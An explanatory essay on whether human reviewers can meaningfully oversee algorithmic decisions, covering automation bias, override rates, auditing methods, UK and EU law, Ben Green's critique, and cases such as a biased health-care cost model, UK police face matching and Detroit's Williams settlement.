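A reviewer who sees the same data as the model can improve on its recommendations only by using the data better. She has a much better chance if she also has information the model lacks. Suppose a model flags 100 claims for suspicious income, 60 of them false and 40 sound. The reviewer can read letters that the model can't, and letters explaining the income accompany 20 of the sound claims and 3 of the false ones. If she pays those 23 claimants, she is right 20 times, compared with about 9 times if she had no letters and paid 23 claimants at random.

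The same letters could also create a disparity. If another group had the same mix of flagged claims but only a quarter of its honest claimants sent a letter, perhaps because many struggle with English, the reviewer would clear 10 of that group's 40 honest claimants instead of 20.

Many reviewers have very little time. In testimony recorded at openparliament.ca, a witness used "quasi-automation" to describe processes in which somebody looks over a result for three to five seconds. At five seconds a case, one person could approve about 5,000 recommendations in a seven-hour day, compared with 28 at 15 minutes a case. Nobody could weigh a family's circumstances in five seconds. The Colorado teams that gained most from a risk score were those discussing difficult cases, often for 15 minutes or more, but that doesn't prove that longer discussions helped, because teams chose which cases to discuss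 at length.

Competence includes knowing how often the model is wrong. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of London police using live facial recognition. Officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. Training may help, but Green also cites research showing that it reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Experience reading files without a score, which many of Allegheny's screeners had, is another kind of competence.

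Most reviewers in courts and child protection already have the formal authority to disagree, but in recruitment some cases never reach a reviewer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in Britain, said that human review must cover every candidate, "not just those who score highly". A recruiter who reads only the applications that a model ranks near the top accepts all its rejections without reviewing them. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions, many of them without realising it.

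Finally, disagreeing must not be much harder for a reviewer than agreeing. Suppose an office expects her to close 100 cases in a seven-hour day. Agreeing takes two minutes, but overriding takes 20 because she has to write down her reasons and find a supervisor. She can override at most 12 cases before she misses her target, however many of the recommendations are wrong. Allegheny's rules place this burden on only one kind of decision, by making it harder to override the tool to close a case than to investigate one. A judge who fears blame for disagreeing may also follow the recommendation to protect herself.

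### Why a low override rate can be a good sign

How often reviewers should override a model depends on how many of its recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who almost never disagree with the model seem to be rubber-stamping its recommendations, and Green found guidance from European and British regulators warning that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with a model too often. The table compares two invented offices that each handle 1,000 recommendations.

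| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 300 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 24 | 45 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 105 |
| Override rate | 3.4% | 15% |
| Wrong final decisions | 16 | 360 |

Reviewers in the first office override few recommendations but catch most of the model's errors. Reviewers in the second override 15 percent, whether or not the recommendations are right, and their office makes more mistakes than it would by always following the model. A regulator who looked only at override rates would investigate the first office, even though review works better there.

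Override rates in real agencies are just as hard to interpret. After Kentucky's 2011 law, judges still required money bail from about 54 percent of the defendants for whom the state recommended release without it. Allegheny's workers declined to investigate about 23 percent of the referrals that qualified for investigation by default, and the judge in Dane County departed from 24.5 percent of the recommendations. Kentucky had the highest override rate of the three, and its overrides created a racial gap among defendants with the same score.

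In Dane County cases where the judge had not seen the formula's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it 30.1 percent of the time, so most of the agreement came from the judge and the formula reaching the same answer separately. Most offices lack this comparison, but they can make it by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases without the recommendation. Reviewers who disagree with the model in 30 percent of those cases, but override it in only 2 percent when they see its recommendation, are probably deferring to it. An override rate of 2 percent is no cause for concern if they disagree in only 3 percent of the sample.

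### Auditing the reviewers

To find out whether review is making decisions fairer, an organisation has to check the reviewers' work as well as the model's. Several kinds of check can each expose patterns that no reviewer would see in her own files.

One way to check whether human review is more than a formality is to re-examine a random sample of the cases in which reviewers agreed with the model. Offices that check only overrides will never find over-reliance, because wrong recommendations that reviewers accepted are recorded as agreements. Suppose an auditor takes 200 refusals from each group that the model recommended and reviewers accepted, rereads them without seeing the recommendation, and finds that 5 percent were wrong in group A and 15 percent in group B. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large. With only 50 files from each group, a similar difference would not be statistically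 significant.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, suggests auditing and sampling, among other measures, in its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025). But the trials in Colorado, Dane County and Northampton County can't show how much such audits improve decisions, because they randomised who saw a score, not whose work an auditor checked.

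Another method is to test reviewers with fictional files. The organisation attaches wrong recommendations to some of the files and counts how many the reviewers catch. It can also give different reviewers the same file under names that suggest different groups, so any consistent difference in their decisions must come from the name. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of ordinary bags.

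Test cases avoid the selective labels problem because the organisation knows the right answer in advance, but detecting a difference between groups takes a fair number of files. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the planted errors in group A's files and 50 percent in group B's, the organisation would need about 93 planted errors per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap, or roughly five per group for each of 20 reviewers. Allegheny's glitch was an accidental version of this test, but a deliberate test could include the large errors and false alarms that the glitch rarely produced.

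A second reviewer can catch some of what the first one misses, but usually less than if their misses were unrelated. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of wrong refusals and their misses are unrelated, only 16 percent will get past both. But if half of the wrong refusals are easy enough that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 80 percent of the rest, each still misses 40 percent overall and 32 percent get past both. The second reviewer helps even less if she has seen the first one's answer or shares her prejudices. In Allegheny, the supervisor who makes the final decision already has the screener's recommendation. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers are less reliable for one group would do better to have a second person judge a random sample from each group without seeing the first decision, and compare how often the two disagree.

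Comparing override rates by group is the easiest check, because the data already exist. Researchers have used it on systems in use, as Albright did in Kentucky. A gap does not prove bias, but an auditor can use it to decide where to look, and must then check the files to see whether the overrides were justified.

These checks protect people only if someone can act on the results. A reviewer can usually reject a single recommendation but can't switch off the model. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers of oversight above the reviewer: longer-term monitoring of group results, and compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining after reading patients' reports. Amsterdam shelved its welfare model after the pilot, which shows that a public body can stop a model when group results are bad. Suspending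 a model that an office already depends on every day would be harder, however. Managers have less room to delay a suspension if they agree in advance on the size of gap that will trigger it.

### What the law counts as meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), an organisation can't avoid this rule by "fabricating human involvement", so having an employee just click "approve" isn't enough. The guidelines require the reviewer's involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the competence and authority to change the decision.

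Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations can now make many such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about these decisions and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can decide by regulation, with Parliament's approval, whether involvement counts as meaningful in particular cases.

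The Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules on automation do not apply to their decisions if a person has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result, whether or not the person takes that opportunity.

For other organisations, the regulator has drafted more detailed tests. According to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance updated in March, a reviewer should:

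- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect it;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every decision, not just in occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement. The audits described above can therefore supplement individual review but not replace it. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. In a draft impact assessment published in May, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were applying the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

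These tests fit a reviewer who checks a model's output, but they are harder to apply to someone who makes a fresh decision. DWP's employees aren't told when a claim reaches them because of a model, so they can hardly consider the model's limitations. Showing them the score and training them to interpret it might meet the ICO's criteria more clearly but make their judgment less independent.

People also lose some rights when a reviewer's involvement is meaningful. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that the UK safeguards do not cover such decisions, even if a model strongly influenced them. Huq argues that an older rule of public law can fill part of the gap. In the *Tameside* case of the 1970s, a minister ordered a council to reorganise its schools without finding out whether the council's own plan was workable. The courts held that a public authority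 must take reasonable steps to get the information it needs to decide. Huq would apply this duty to the model as well as the facts of the case, so an authority that relied heavily on risk scores would have to ask whether they were suitable and reliable.

The duty gives limited protection. Courts intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further checks would have been sensible. Huq reports that Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks the standard can adapt, because the more an authority relies on a model, the more important information about that model becomes.

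In the EU, Article 14 of the AI Act will add rules for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Companies must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

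These duties do not yet apply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed the main deadline for these uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the human oversight requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, the Act will take full effect in 2028. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time.

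Britain has no equivalent law, though a parliamentary committee wants one. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) made non-binding recommendations to the government, including an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), also recommends stronger UK GDPR rules on automated decisions, because having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains the committee's standard that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs real permission and practical power to act on that view in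 the time available.

These standards all concern the conditions of review, so a reviewer could meet every ICO criterion and still wrongly refuse honest claimants in group B four times as often as those in group A. The tests for meaningful involvement would not help those claimants, though discrimination law might.

### Ben Green's objection

Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight of algorithms that governments rely on. Green surveyed 41 documents on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of policy guidance, and 10 documents about risk scores used in criminal justice or in Allegheny County. The documents took three approaches to oversight.

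| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | A nominal human role can be enough to avoid the rule |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients do not reliably help |

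Definitions of meaningful oversight usually include the power to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of it, and attention to all the relevant information. Green finds evidence against each of them. Judges already have the power to disagree and often use it to detain people whom the algorithm would release. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice. People who try to consider everything still give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. In simulated cases, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to focus more on risk and less on other considerations.

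Green also thinks the task itself may be impossible. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one. Better screens and training might help. Green calls how much they could help an open empirical question, but doubts they can remove the problem.

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers can't provide the promised protection, by making a bad algorithm seem safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings to accompany the score and relied on judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green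 finds this reasoning contradictory, because a score that changes no sentences is useless, and if it does change them, the court should have examined its accuracy and fairness directly.

Oversight also shifts blame to the people with the least control. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The police chief blamed a bad investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. But police leaders and the companies had deployed the system in a city with a large Black population, even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces. EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's term for people in the detective's position, "moral crumple zones", because they take the blame and protect the system, much as a car's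 crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with institutional oversight. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm for a particular decision. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights, was poorly suited to the decision or could not be trusted, the agency could not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency would also need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that its proposed oversight works. Second, the agency would publish this justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it through a democratic process.

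### Can oversight be made to work?

People who defend human oversight accept much of Green's evidence. EDPS lists 12 flawed assumptions about oversight, including that automation does not influence human judgment and that reviewers have the authority to decide. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that bad arrangements can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. They conclude that organisations should design oversight more carefully, with suitable staff, tools and procedures.

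They also set three goals of increasing difficulty. The easiest is for a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits, the next is for a person to detect and correct the system's errors, and the hardest is for people and the system together to outperform either alone. An organisation that needs only the first can succeed even if its reviewers would fail at the third. Crick summarises a similar point from Rebecca Crootof and colleagues, who argue that people in these systems have different jobs, such as correcting errors, slowing a process down or justifying its results. A reviewer who is poor at spotting wrong predictions might still be good at explaining a decision to the person it affects.

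Part of the disagreement is about what "human oversight" means. Green uses the term only for a person's judgment on a specific prediction when the algorithm makes it. Gaube and colleagues also include monitoring results over months and retraining the model, which Green's evidence does not address. Johann Laux, one of Gaube's co-authors, has proposed "institutionalised distrust", which Crick describes as shifting attention from the individual reviewer to the surrounding institution's incentives, information and competence. Green wants something similar but would add public approval before the model is used.

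Results from working systems partly support each side. Kentucky fits Green's account well, but in Colorado, workers who had a risk score seem to have protected children at least as well as the tool would have alone. Those workers had colleagues, time and information that the tool lacked. The trial did not vary these conditions, so it can't show which of them mattered.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about when an agency should have to prove that its oversight works. Green wants proof before adoption, while *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous assessment of whether human control is effective. Good evidence usually comes from trials with real cases, so an agency would need permission for a limited trial before it could meet Green's test. Public approval also doesn't guarantee fairness, since a majority might approve a model whose errors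 fall on a minority. But with continuous assessment, an agency may discover that oversight has failed only after the model has affected thousands of people. By then it may have cut the staff it would need to work without the model.

Better oversight is also expensive. Spending 15 minutes on each of 100,000 flagged claims a year would take 25,000 hours, the work of about 16 full-time employees, and test cases and second readings would add to that. Many organisations buy these systems to save this kind of work. The ICO notes that automated recruitment processes "are explicitly designed to reduce human labour", so an employer who reviews every candidate properly may lose much of the saving.

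## When is repairing the model the better remedy?

Skilled reviewers with plenty of time can still fail to protect people from a biased model, because they can correct only the mistakes that reach them and that they can recognise. Suppose a model wrongly passes over a share e of the people in a group who should have been picked. A share s of those mistakes reaches a reviewer, and she corrects a share k of the ones she sees. The share who still lose out is:

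remaining error = e × (1 − s × k)

Suppose the model rejects 10 percent of deserving people in group A and 30 percent in group B, and a reviewer sees half of these mistakes in each group. Even if she corrected every mistake she saw in group B and none in group A, 15 percent of deserving people in group B would still be rejected, compared with 10 percent in group A. To close the gap, the organisation would have to repair the model or send her many more cases.

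People whom the model passes over often never reach a reviewer, which keeps s low. A model that predicts the wrong thing keeps k low, because its recommendation can look correct in every file. It is also hard to raise k when the reviewer sees only what the model saw, unlike Allegheny's screeners, who could check wrong scores against the correct records.

When there are many cases to review, reviewers can't keep both s and k high. A recruiter with ten hours for 2,000 applications can spend 18 seconds on each, which keeps k low, or three minutes on each of the 200 that the model ranks highest, which keeps s low.

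### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Doctors may correct little when a model has the wrong target, as an American case shows. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial model that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The study used records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The model, which did not use race, gave each patient a risk score. Patients in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

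The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost. Sicker patients usually cost more. However, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because Black patients had more trouble getting care.

Suppose two men have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. One sees his specialists regularly and has $9,000 a year in medical bills, while the other can't take time off work for appointments and has $7,200. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will give the second man a lower score, and an auditor who compares its predictions with later bills will find nothing wrong. In the real data, Black patients at the cutoff for automatic entry averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, and white patients averaged 3.8.

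Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models to predict different targets. When the target was cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the top 3 percent were Black, compared with 26.7 percent when the target was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness count is still imperfect, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

The doctors did little to correct the original bias, though they seemed well placed to do so because they knew their patients and could read their full records. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues compared this with two simulations that enrolled the same number of patients at each level of the score. Picking patients at random at each level would have made the figure 18.3 percent, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses would have made it 26.9 percent. The doctors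 therefore achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that was possible without changing how many people entered at each score. The records don't show whether they failed to notice the sicker patients, had no time to look for them, or had other reasons for their choices.

The researchers also worked with the model's manufacturer, which found the same bias in national data on 3.7 million patients. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent, and no hospital had to retrain its doctors.

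New York's insurance and health departments also wrote to UnitedHealth, the manufacturer's parent company, in October 2019, demanding an explanation. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination through tools that support decisions about patients. It required health-care providers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A provider that looked only for such inputs would have missed the 2019 model, because it did not use race as an input.

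### Face matching in the UK Police National Database

British police use software to compare a picture of an unknown person's face, usually from CCTV, a phone or social media, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The software's recommendation is a list of similar faces. According to a government *Summary* (2025) of tests on the system, a trained operator examines the list and passes any match she confirms to an investigating officer, who reviews it again and looks for other evidence.

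A false match mainly threatens people whose photographs are in the database, because it can make one of them a suspect in a crime someone else committed. Some of these people face this risk only because police forces kept photographs they should have deleted.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the Cognitec software. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, mostly real custody photographs. The database included the volunteer's own photograph in some searches but not in others, where any match was therefore false. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score, and police can set a threshold below which it returns no match. The table shows results at three thresholds.

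| Group | False match at 0.7 | False match at 0.8 | Correct match found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

Critics often quote the finding that false matches were about 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at a threshold of 0.8. That ratio is unstable because the rate for white women is close to zero, but the difference between the rates is far too large to be due to chance.

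The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the people police search for had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as the people they arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Black women would be 9 percent of these false matches but only 1 percent of the arrests in the calculation. White men would be 29 percent of the false matches and 69 percent of the arrests. These figures probably overstate how often minorities would appear, because the test database, unlike the real one, had equal numbers of images from each group. They still show that when error rates differ, a small group's share of false matches can be much larger than its share of searches.

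### A higher threshold, for one month

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 greatly reduced the gap in false matches. The false match rate for Black women fell from 9.9 to 1.2 percent, while the share of correct matches found across all groups fell only from 99.0 to 97.4 percent. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found only 91.9 percent of the correct ones. It also missed more Black people than white or Asian people, so the disparity moved from false matches to missed matches.

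Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, ordered a higher threshold. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

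How much that loss mattered depends on how many of the lost matches were correct. Suppose the threshold rose from 0.7 to 0.9 and the software worked as well as it did in the laboratory. A 14 percent match rate at 0.9 would mean that the person police were looking for was in the database in only about 15 of every 100 searches. At 0.7, the software would return matches in about 43 of those searches, but in 28 of the 43 the person would not be in the database, so most of the extra matches would be wrong.

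However, the laboratory's photographs were much clearer than a typical CCTV still. A blurred picture lowers the similarity score of a correct match, so forces may also have lost many real suspects. The government and the council refused to disclose the threshold, and it's impossible to tell from the match rates alone whether this happened. Police could have followed up a sample of the leads that the higher threshold removed and counted how many identified the right person.

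### Did visual checks remove the disparity?

The government relied heavily on human review in its response. Its published summary states that visual checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, and that police reissued their training and guidance to keep the bias from influencing investigations. A minister's answer, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025), confirms that these checks existed before the tests.

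No published evidence shows that the checks removed the disparity. The laboratory tested only the software and said in its report that it did not evaluate whether operators reduced the bias. Finding out whether operators correct the bias would require measuring how often they reject false matches from each group.

The checks would have to be very good. At a threshold of 0.8, when the person searched for is not in the database, the software returns false matches in about 99 of 1,000 searches for Black women and 1 of 1,000 for white women. If operators reject 90 percent of false matches for both groups, about 10 remain for Black women and 0.1 for white women. Far fewer people are at risk, but Black women are still about 100 times as likely to be wrongly matched. To bring the false match rate for Black women down to the rate for white women before any check, operators would have to reject 99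 percent of the false matches for Black women.

Operators also have little to add at this stage, because they compare the same faces as the software. The comparison is unusually hard, since the software has searched millions of photographs and listed the people who look most like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on similar lists from an Australian passport system. Participants erred on more than half of the tests with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Specially trained examiners did better by 20 percentage points, so expert training may help.

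The investigating officer can contribute more by looking for evidence unrelated to the face, such as phone records or an alibi, but officers may not do this. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-matching software, summarises an official inspection of police forces published in November. Inspectors found that some officers had relied too heavily on possible matches without enough other checks. Police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74 percent returned at least one possible match. They did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect without any record of why.

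These gaps in the records also weaken the most reassuring evidence, which is that forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database as of November 2025. According to Wilding and Boffey, who described those reports, nobody knew how many people police had questioned because of a false match. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee later raised allegations that police had wrongly arrested men from ethnic minorities after face-recognition errors, including one case after the laboratory's report. Those allegations don't establish how often the visual checks fail.

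Reissuing guidance is a weak remedy on its own. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed a model they knew to be biased as often as they followed a fair one.

### The regulator and the replacement

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias more than a year after police chiefs did. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), issued on 5 December, called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier and asked the government for urgent clarity. The ICO was still examining the issue in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff* reports that the ICO also audited five forces' use of facial recognition and made 107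 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted in full or in part.

Meanwhile, the government had chosen to repair the model by replacing it with an algorithm from another company, Idemia, rather than a newer version of the Cognitec software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that the software dated from 2020 and that Cognitec had updated it several times since. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the new algorithm found every correct match and made no false ones for any group across a range of thresholds in laboratory tests. If it did as well on real cases, police would no longer have to choose between fewer false matches and more leads.

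Clear photographs of volunteers are an easier test than police work, so the government planned operational tests for early 2026. The parliamentary committee wrote to ask whether forces outside this pilot were still using the old algorithm. In November 2026, inspectors still described the police algorithm as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. The new algorithm had apparently not replaced the old one nationwide, almost a year after the government announced its purchase.

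The government also plans to change the oversight of police forces. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published in November, promises a new law and an independent body with powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. Such a body could require forces to publish the error rates of their operators as well as their software.

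### Detroit limits what a match can justify

Detroit took a different approach after police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams, the man in Green's example, in January 2020 for stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours. Before the arrest, they had shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. The contractor had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the surveillance video, so the identification was another comparison between the video and Williams's face, although it looked like separate evidence.

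Williams sued, and the city settled *Williams v. City of Detroit* in June 2024. The settlement left the algorithm alone but restricted how police could use its matches:

- Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or on a match followed by a photo line-up.
- They may not put someone in a photo line-up because of a match unless they have other reliable evidence linking that person to the crime.
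- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must review past cases, going back to 2017, in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

These rules address the weakness in Britain's visual checks by requiring evidence from outside the images. Police cannot arrest someone over a false match if nothing else connects that person to the crime, however convincing the resemblance. The rules could prevent many of the worst consequences of a biased algorithm. But the algorithm may still produce more false leads about Black people, and police can still investigate those leads. A person whom officers question at work suffers some harm even if they never arrest him.

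Little is known about the settlement's effects. There seems to be no published comparison of wrongful arrests, or of police questioning by race, before and after it. Counting known cases would not help much because there are so few. In the five and a half years before the settlement, three people, all Black, publicly accused Detroit police of wrongfully arresting them after false matches. At that rate, one would expect about 1.3 more cases by December 2026 if the settlement had changed nothing, with a 27 percent chance of none. The required review of old cases could produce better evidence if the department published how many matches were wrong and what happened to each person.

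### Training a model to pass cases to people

An organisation can also change the model and the oversight together. In selective deferral, also called learning to defer, a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a reviewer. Its developers train it to choose which cases to pass on by minimising the expected value of:

(1 − s(x)) × L(m(x), y) + s(x) × [L(h, y) + c]

Here x is the information the model has about a case and y is the right decision. The model's decision is m(x), and the reviewer's is h. The function s(x) is 1 if the model passes the case to the reviewer and 0 if it doesn't. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and c is the loss from a review, including the reviewer's time and the delay.

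The model should pass a case to the reviewer when its own expected loss is higher than the reviewer's plus c, the loss added by a review. Suppose a wrong decision counts as a loss of 1 and a review adds 0.05. If the model has a 30 percent chance of being wrong and the reviewer has a 15 percent chance, passing the case on lowers the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.20. If the reviewer had a 28 percent chance of being wrong, passing it on would raise the expected loss to 0.33, so the model should decide. The rule therefore depends on how much better the reviewer would do, not only on how uncertain the model is.

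Developers can add a fairness term, λ × D, where D is a disparity in the final decisions and λ sets how much accuracy they would give up to reduce it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) tested this approach in *Predict Responsibly*, using data about reoffending and health. They found that a model that learned when to defer to people could make the combined system more accurate and less biased, even when those people were biased. But the people were simulated, and the model had plentiful data from which to learn their habits.

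Deferral can also put a heavier burden on one group. In a hypothetical benefits office, the model is wrong on 5 percent of easy claims and 30 percent of hard ones. It was trained on fewer past claims from group B, so a larger share of that group's claims are hard. Reviewers are wrong on 15 percent of hard claims and take ten days to decide.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims passed to a reviewer | 10% | 40% |
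| Errors if the model decides everything | 7.5% | 15% |
| Errors with deferral | 6% | 9% |
| Average extra wait | 1 day | 4 days |

Deferral reduces errors in both groups and narrows the gap from 7.5 to 3 percentage points, but group B waits four times as long on average. Similarly, DWP's model already sends non-UK nationals to a reviewer more than twice as often as UK nationals. An office that audited only its final decisions would miss this difference.

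The result is worse if reviewers treat group B more harshly. If they were wrong on 35 percent of the group's hard claims, deferral would raise its error rate to 17 percent, above the 15 percent for the model alone. Developers who used the reviewers' average error rate for both groups might not notice the increase. A model trained on separate rates would not defer those claims, but it would still get 30 percent of them wrong. The office would do better to collect more data on group B and repair the model.

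When a model refers its least confident cases to reviewers, its decisions on the remaining cases can become less fair. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that declined to answer when they were least confident. Average accuracy rose on the cases they answered, but the gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell. A model can be confidently wrong about an underrepresented group, and those mistakes never reach a reviewer.

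Training such a model also requires past cases with both a reviewer's decision and a reliable record of the right answer. Selective labels often make that record incomplete. Reviewers may behave differently once they receive only hard cases, so an organisation would have to keep measuring their errors for each group and retrain the model as those errors changed.
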